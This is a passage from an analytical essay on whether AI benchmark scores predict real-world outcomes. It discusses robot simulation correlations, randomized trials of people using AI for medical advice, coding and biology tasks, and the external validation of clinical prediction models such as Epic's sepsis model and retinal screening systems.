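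Some of the highest figures come from studies of easier questions. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model was given the movements that the policy had made in the real session, so it had to predict only whether they would work, not what the policy would do. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 on general handling tasks and 0.74 across all tasks. Both figures are for a single policy, so a developer can use them to see which tasks are hard for that policy, but not to choose between policies.

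Pooling tasks can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that in simulation, method A scores 90% on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, while method B scores 80% and 10%. On the real robot, A scores 80% and 10%, while B scores 90% and 20%. The correlation across the four method-task pairs is 0.96, yet on both tasks the method that does worse on the real robot scores higher in simulation. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 method-task pairs because correlations based on a few methods per task are unstable, but it also reports MMRV within each task, which would reveal these wrong rankings.

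Physical trials make these comparisons possible because success is easy to define and the trials are easy to repeat. Researchers can see whether the spoon ended up in the bowl, whichever simulator they used. They can also put the robot back in the same position, try another policy, and have a result within minutes. When they change the simulator, they can compare it with the real results they already have. A company using a language model to draft contracts would need months to see how the contracts turned out, and its staff might not agree on what counts as a good one.

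The room is still a laboratory, though. Kadian and colleagues warn against using their room to judge how well robots navigate in general, and Jain and colleagues tested only rigid objects. A policy that does well in both the simulator and the laboratory could still fail in a kitchen, where it would also have to handle soft objects such as wet cloths.

### Few systems, many relatives

The precision of a correlation between two sets of scores depends on the number of systems, not the number of test questions or trials. The table gives rough 95% intervals for an observed Pearson correlation of 0.7, assuming the systems are independent.

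| Number of systems | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| 23 | 0.40 to 0.86 |
| 53 | 0.53 to 0.82 |

The robotics retest compared five policies, and a random ordering of five would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. More trials of the same five would measure each policy more precisely, but wouldn't show whether the simulator predicts how a sixth would perform.

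The systems compared are rarely independent of each other either. Three of the six policies in SIMPLER's main comparison were the same model at different stages of training, including one from the very beginning, which almost any test could distinguish from the finished version. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares eight variants of one policy, and *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) uses successive training stages as data points. Such comparisons help a developer decide which version to keep, but they are less useful to a buyer, who is usually choosing between companies.

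The language-model studies have the same problem. Five of the 19 models in the Kickstarter tournament were versions of GPT-5, and most of these ranked the projects almost identically. In the extreme case where all models in a family behave alike, the 23 models in the commonsense study would count as only six independent models, and the interval for a correlation of 0.7 would run from −0.26 to 0.96. Two easily copied methods address this problem. Desai and colleagues resample whole families when they calculate their intervals, and Gevers and Daelemans predict results for families left out of the regression.

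Better outcome data is much harder to get. In the commonsense study, the predicted outcome was scores on other multiple-choice tests, and in the maintenance competition it was scores on more scenarios from the same organizers. The Kickstarter study had a real outcome, but no investor used the forecasts to make a decision. For maintenance agents, Patel and colleagues suggest recording how often operators override the agent, whether incidents become rarer, and how many alarms are false, but they don't yet have such data for any of the agents they discuss.

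## Randomized trials in which people use the AI

Most correlation studies compare one score that a system earned by itself with another. A randomized trial instead measures what people achieve when they have the system and what similar people achieve when they don't. For person $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be the result with access to the AI and $Y_i(0)$ the result without it. The average effect of access is then

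$$\tau=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\big)$$

Nobody can observe how the same person would do on the same task both with and without access to the AI. But if a coin flip decides who gets access, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, and the difference between their averages estimates $\tau$, the average effect of access. Without the coin flip, the keenest staff might adopt the AI first and do well because they are keen.

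A benchmark score doesn't measure $Y_i(0)$, the outcome person $i$ would have without the AI. A coding model that fixes 80% of the bugs in a benchmark gets the same score whether the engineers who buy it could have fixed all of those bugs alone or none of them.

Randomization justifies a conclusion about the people in the trial, with the tasks and the AI they had. It gives no reason to expect the same effect for other people, other tasks or next year's model. The trial also measures the effect of giving people access to the AI, not the effect of using it well, since some people will ignore it or use it badly. A company usually wants to know the effect of access before it buys licences, because it can't guarantee that its staff will use the AI well.

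### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each from five options, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The 1,298 participants, a sample of British adults chosen to resemble the national population, each played the patient in one or two scenarios.

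Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
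| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group was more likely than the AI users to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. If a third of the AI users' answers named one, that ratio implies that about 47% of the control group's did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of choices across all groups were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

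The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with users, partly because users left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 of the opening messages gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16 conversations, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

More information was lost after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of them correct, which is little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. The models also gave some plainly bad advice. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

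Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, taken from the MedQA benchmark. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but across the scenarios their scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients did better than real ones, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a model with a scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their results were weakly related to the actions real people chose and showed no relation to the conditions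 real people named.

These comparisons are across only ten scenarios. For Command R+, the estimated slope between simulated and real results on conditions was −0.01 with a margin of 0.51, so a moderate relation is still possible. The trial also tested only three models, too few to show whether exam scores can be used to pick the model that helps people most. It does show that a high exam score doesn't guarantee that users will do well.

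The data are from August to October 2024, and today's models are far stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would do better. More medical knowledge would hardly have helped participants name conditions, since the models alone already named them correctly about 95% of the time. A newer model could help more by asking about missing symptoms and making clear which of its suggestions matters most. The participants were also not ill but were paid £2.25 to act out common conditions. Someone with a frightening headache might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse.

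### Benchmark questions asked by people

An exam question and a medical scenario differ in many ways, so the comparison with MedQA mixes the effect of adding a user with the effect of changing the question. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, kept the questions the same. They took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU and had online workers answer them by chatting with an AI. The main study had 650 workers, who were randomly given either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and earned ten cents for each right answer. Some had to try each question themselves before using the AI.

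When the researchers tested the models in a common way, by asking for only a single letter as the answer, the scores differed from the accuracy of people using the models by 21 percentage points on average. When the models could answer in their own words, the difference fell to 10 points. About half of the apparent effect of adding a user therefore came from the answer format, which a benchmark maker can change without recruiting participants.

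Answering in their own words, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points on average. Among people using the models, the lead was 9 points for those who went straight to the AI and 5 for those who had tried the question first. A simple model shows why a lead would shrink. Let $a$ be the chance that the AI gives the right answer in a conversation, $k$ the chance that the user then submits it, and $f$ the chance that the user gets the question right when the AI does not. Then

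$$\text{user's accuracy}=a\,k+(1-a)\,f$$

and, if $k$ and $f$ are the same for both AIs, the difference between them is

$$(a_1-a_2)(k-f)$$

With $k=0.9$ and $f=0.4$, a 25-point lead becomes 12.5 points. Users who know more have a higher $f$, so it matters less which AI they have.

A lead shrinks further if users get less out of the better model, which also happened. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations in which users answered wrongly although GPT-4o always got the question right on its own. It had given these users the right answer only 36% of the time. Most of them had asked a related question instead of copying the original, often leaving out something essential. Only 34% of all conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user passing on the question almost word for word and submitting the AI's answer.

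Users also corrected the AI. People using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. For GPT-4o the figures were 15% and 57%. Among people who answered first by themselves and then with an AI, 54% of wrong answers became right and 10% of right answers became wrong. If the small model is much cheaper, a buyer might reasonably choose it on these results, even though it scores lower on the benchmark.

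Chang and colleagues tried to make such tests cheaper by training a language model on the real conversations to imitate users. Before this training, its results on new questions had a correlation of about 0.4 with real users' accuracy. Like the simulated patients in the medical trial, the untrained version rarely made the mistakes people make. After training, the correlation was 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. But asking Llama the questions directly gave a correlation of 0.61, so the simulated user added little for that model.

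### Gains that a benchmark would miss

People can also do better with a model than its benchmark score suggests. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a trial in which 573 consultants attempted data science tasks outside their expertise. The researchers chose tasks that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Consultants who had ChatGPT and some training in using it still scored higher than the control group on all three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. ChatGPT would have failed a benchmark of these tasks, and that result would have suggested that it was useless for them.

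How readily people follow an AI also varies. In the medical trial, participants ended up naming a relevant condition in at most about half of the conversations in which the model had named one. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) found much more deference among 50 experts in causal inference who analysed data with an AI agent. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the experts chose the option it favoured 86% of the time. Since neither option was wrong, this figure measures influence rather than accuracy. But it suggests that $k$ may be much higher when an agent does the analysis than when a chatbot only gives advice, in which case a figure from one setting would be a poor guide to the other.

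In earlier research, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was stronger alone. That conclusion may have been too pessimistic, according to a reanalysis that the Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*. Participants in the medical trial responded to at most two scenarios, so they had little chance to learn how to use a model well.

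The choice of outcome can reverse a trial's conclusion. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help. But after about ten minutes of help, those who lost access did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. A trial that ended with the AI session would have recorded only a benefit. The later decline matters a great deal to a school, though it may not matter to a company whose staff will always have the AI.

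### Developers working on their own projects

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has run the best-known trials with programmers. Earlier trials mostly used artificial tasks. In one, people with AI built a basic web server 56% faster. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) was designed to be closer to ordinary work. Its 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

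Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had forecast that it would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

Because the developers described each task before it was randomly assigned, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the work into more pieces. The code also had to satisfy each project's usual reviewers. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other nine. Many of the supported explanations were specific to the setting, so Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help the same developers.

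METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by then, but says the data can't reliably show by how much.

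The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on the tasks developers submit and 50% on the ones they hold back. If they hold back 30% of their work, the true saving is 18.5%, but even a perfectly randomized trial of the submitted tasks would measure only 5%.

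Holding back tasks changes which work the result applies to. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, which damaged the comparison itself. One developer finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were mostly long ones, work without AI would look faster than it was, and AI would look less useful. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

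METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise be worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured speedups, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

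These self-reports may still be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could check the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

The latest design compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and all had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

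This comparison comes close to testing whether a benchmark ranking predicts which of two models will help people more, as it is supposed to. But it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and it covers only one task, so it can't show how the speed-up varies between tasks. The figure of 1.8 also depends on how quickly people were still improving near the end. If progress with Opus 4.6 had almost stopped by the sixth hour, a small advantage in the final result would count as several hours saved.

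### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that language models could help people without training do dangerous biological work. Leading models have outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help novices. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks relevant to biosecurity. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

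Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that this is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The 95% interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

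Other results favoured the AI group. On one task, 68.8% of its members succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

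AI helped people less in the trial than the knowledge tests would suggest. Unlike the trial, the tests use questions that experts write in technical language a novice wouldn't think to use, and answering them requires no manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that demonstrations taught some things that text did not. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI lowered their estimates of how much it helped them, while the people without it raised their estimates of how much it would have helped.

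Practice alone doesn't seem to have solved the problem. All participants had received four hours of training in using language models, and on the only task with enough successes to analyse, those who used the models more did not succeed more often.

Giving novices the tests themselves is one way to separate the difficulty of questioning a model from the difficulty of the physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this with eight benchmarks, two of which Hong and colleagues mention as common measures of the models' biological ability. Only ten participants took the written and multiple-choice tests, so the results show little about how novices differ from one another.

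### What a trial report has to specify

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines and a template for stating a result. The statement must specify the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison, the period, and the limits beyond which more evidence is needed. For METR's first trial, it would read roughly as follows. Among 16 experienced developers working on their own mature open-source projects, permission to use AI increased the time per task by an estimated 19% (interval 2% to 39%), compared with working without generative AI, between February and June 2025. Applying this result to other developers, projects or later tools requires further evidence.

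That is much less quotable than "AI slows programmers down", but it would have prepared readers for the different result a year later.

The guidelines also set a stricter threshold for new causal claims, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the AI made no difference. If METR's interval is a 95% confidence interval, it implies a p-value of about 0.03, so by this standard the slowdown was suggestive and not established. The medical trial's finding that AI users named fewer relevant conditions meets the threshold, with a p-value below 0.001 for each model.

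Researchers should also keep the model version fixed and check whether people in the control group use AI anyway. In the biology trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional use, and excluding them changed no conclusions. The models did change during the trial, because participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when the companies released them. Hong and colleagues allowed this because a real novice would also have switched to the newer models. But the result therefore describes access to the best models available that summer, so nobody can repeat the trial exactly.

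No one has yet shown that following the guidelines leads to better research. They are most useful for spotting incomplete claims, such as a headline about "doctors" or "programmers" that omits what the comparison group was allowed to use.

### Whether more realism helps

Bean and colleagues recommend that once models do well with invented scenarios, testing could move towards "increasingly realistic conditions". However, Reiss warned that a series of ever more realistic experiments may not get closer to the truth about the situation they are meant to represent, because the distortions in the experiments may interact.

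Making a trial more realistic in one respect can make it much less accurate. Suppose that real patients who use a chatbot choose the right course of action 50% of the time. In a scenario trial, participants have nothing at stake, which lowers the figure by 15 points, but they also get a clear written list of symptoms, which raises it by 12. The result is 47%, which is nearly right. A second trial keeps the list but offers rewards large enough that participants try as hard as real patients would, and the result is 62%. If people who try harder also read the list more carefully, the list might add 20 points instead of 12, and the result would be 70%. Studying each distortion separately would not have revealed those extra 8 points.

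METR's trials let developers choose their own tasks, which made the trials more realistic, and required them to do half of the tasks without AI, which made the trials controlled experiments. This seems to have worked well enough in early 2025. Once developers had come to depend on AI, though, they chose tasks in ways that let them avoid working without it. Free choice would probably have done little harm if everyone had had AI, and losing access to AI couldn't have changed the choice of tasks if everyone had been set the same one. METR's latest design drops both features, so it loses the realism that set the first trial apart from earlier ones.

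The warning doesn't apply in the same way to a trial in the target setting, and it isn't a reason to prefer artificial trials. A company that randomly gives an assistant to half its teams doesn't have to guess how closely an experiment elsewhere resembles its work. Its trial can still change how people behave, as METR's did, and it doesn't measure the effect of next year's model.

When nobody can run such a trial, it helps to know which way each study is likely to be wrong. METR's second trial probably understates the benefit of AI, and its survey probably overstates it. The trial's estimates of 4% and 18% less time mean working 1.04 and 1.22 times as fast, while the median survey answer was 3 times. The true speedup for those kinds of worker may well lie in between, but the range is too wide to show whether a firm should reorganize its work around AI.

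The trials may be more useful for showing which problems to look for in real use. A health service that offers a chatbot can check its own records to see how often patients' opening messages leave out important symptoms, and whether the chatbot then asks about them. It can do this without deciding how closely British adults acting out a scenario resemble its patients.

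## Tests of medical models at new hospitals

Medicine has tested finished prediction models on new populations for longer than any other field. Most of these models are narrower than a chatbot. They take an X-ray or a patient's chart and return a number, such as the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals usually record what happens to the patient afterwards, so researchers can compare the number with the outcome.

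### How external validation works

Researchers freeze the model so that they can't adjust it to suit the new patients. They pick patients whose data the developers did not use, either from another hospital or from a different period at the same one. They give the model only what staff knew before the outcome, and compare its predictions with what happened. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with *internal validation*, which uses patients from the original population and so resembles the holdout method for benchmarks.

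*Discrimination* is how well a model separates patients who have the disease from those who don't. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk, about ten of them will have the disease. If that model doubled every predicted risk, its AUC would stay the same, but it would be badly calibrated.

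The hospital sets a threshold, and the model raises an alarm to staff for every score above it. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients who trigger an alarm, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients who don't. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at two hospitals, but the disease is much rarer at the second.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
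| Patients with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| True alarms | 160 | 8 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 67% | 7% |

If ill patients look alike at both hospitals, and healthy ones do too, the AUC is also the same, because it doesn't depend on the share of patients who are ill. At hospital B, though, staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. HealthExec describes a real case in primary care, where an eye-screening system with a specificity of 92% flagged 17 patients, 15 of them wrongly.

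The AUC can also fall when nothing is wrong with the model, if the new patients are more alike and therefore harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 on new patients. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from testing on a more uniform group.

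A model's calibration can get worse while its AUC stays about the same. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, gave patients in Britain and Ireland an average risk of 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% died. By 2011 it gave an average risk of 7.6%, about 2.7 times the actual death rate of 2.8%. Its AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so someone who checked only the AUC would have missed the problem.

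### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic Systems' records software. In 2018, Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, it flagged only 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

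The biggest known difference was in how the two groups defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis from doctors' first response, such as an order for antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognized. The Michigan researchers used a more clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a doctor had intervened. Singh said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, because the two groups measured different things.

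The drop to 0.63 therefore reflects both a new hospital and a new definition, and the study can't separate their effects. Still, 0.63 is the more useful figure for a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors notice the problem.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms, but it would also raise the share of sepsis cases the model misses above 67%.

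Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. For each health system, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

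| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four health systems, and this time the AUCs roughly matched or exceeded those Epic had reported (0.83 to 0.86). But each system had first adjusted the model using data from its own past patients, so the study doesn't show how well the model works at a hospital that skips that step.

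MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differ widely. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that begins in hospital. The Michigan and Oregon sites were referral centres with more complicated patients. Laboratory routines also mattered, because the model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

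Test results also depend on how researchers count alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the second version of a sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but 0.62 for individual scores, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. A single alert during a long stay is enough to count as a success in the whole-stay measure, but a nurse has to decide what to do about each alert as it appears.

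### Pneumonia on X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) trained the same kind of neural network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both. They tested each version on new X-rays from these two sources and from Indiana. The table gives the AUCs.

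| Trained on | Same source as the training data | The other hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.93 | – | 0.82 |

The pooled model's AUC of 0.93 mostly reflects the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals, rather than a gain from pooling the data. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. A rule that ranked X-rays only by hospital, with all of Mount Sinai's above all of the NIH's, would have had an AUC of 0.86. The pooled model's AUC was only 0.81 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.73 on the NIH's, about the same as for the models trained at one hospital.

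A network could easily learn such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to recognize the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two sites. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate emergency X-rays from ward X-rays, which were taken on a different manufacturer's machines.

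Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by training networks on equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and changing only how common pneumonia was at each. The larger the difference, the better a patient's hospital predicted the disease. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.74 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.73 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.90 on X-rays from those hospitals and fell to 0.64 in Indiana.

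Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip fracture study that supports the same conclusion. A network's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.67 when researchers compared patients matched on traits such as age and weight, and to 0.52 when they also matched details such as the scanner.

The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The pooled model's AUC there could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89, so it is unclear whether it was better than the models trained at one hospital. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which are used for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility, so the hospital's 34% pneumonia rate may partly reflect how its radiologists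 wrote their reports.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google developed a system that checks photographs of the eye for this damage. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, and getting a specialist's reading could take up to ten weeks. The system could in principle give a result in ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

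For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the system at 11 Thai clinics. Its developers had designed it to reject poor photographs, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused more delays, and one nurse said a clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

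Real use differed in the lighting, the pace of work and what happened to a patient after a rejection, which a test on a fixed set of good images would not include. These differences do not mean that the system misread the photographs it accepted. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede writes that the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists first reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, which avoided some unnecessary trips.

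The system remained accurate in Thai clinics. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, and its specificity was almost identical to theirs.

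The system has since done well on a much larger scale in India. After it had screened about 600,000 people there, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, had eye specialists grade a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites. Sensitivity for severe disease was 97% and specificity was 96.4%. The system rated a few severe cases as moderate, but it referred all 146 severe cases in the sample to an eye doctor, so the true share of severe cases it fails to refer is probably below about 2%.

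These figures cover only gradable images on which three specialists agreed, so they leave out the hardest ones. Google had also trained the system partly on images from Indian hospitals. The problem seen in the Thai clinics remains. The system rejected 21% of all photographs and about a third of those from people over 60, while the specialists found only 13% of all photographs ungradable.

Other eye-screening systems have done much worse after a change of equipment. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a commercial system developed on photographs of dilated pupils, taken by experts with fixed hospital cameras. Its sensitivity was 72% when field workers in India used handheld cameras house to house and didn't dilate the pupils. In *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images*, a system trained on handheld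 images reached 94%. This suggests the camera was a large part of the problem, though the 94% comes from an internal validation and would probably be lower at a new site.

### How often performance falls

Reviews show that these cases are not unusual. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found 572 studies of models that predict when intensive-care patients will get worse. Only 84 (15%) included a test at a new hospital, though the share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in 2022. On average, the AUC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital. It fell by more than 0.05 for about half of the models and rose by more than 0.05 for 5.5%.

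The average loss is fairly small, but results ranged from a gain of 0.14 to a loss of 0.39, so the average is a poor predictor of the change at any particular hospital. The sample of hospitals is also narrow, since more than four-fifths of the tested models used one or both of the same two public American datasets. Rockenschaub and colleagues excluded models that read free text, so their figures don't cover language models that work from doctors' notes. They also compared only AUCs, which measure discrimination, while *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) warns that calibration is more likely than discrimination to worsen in new patients.

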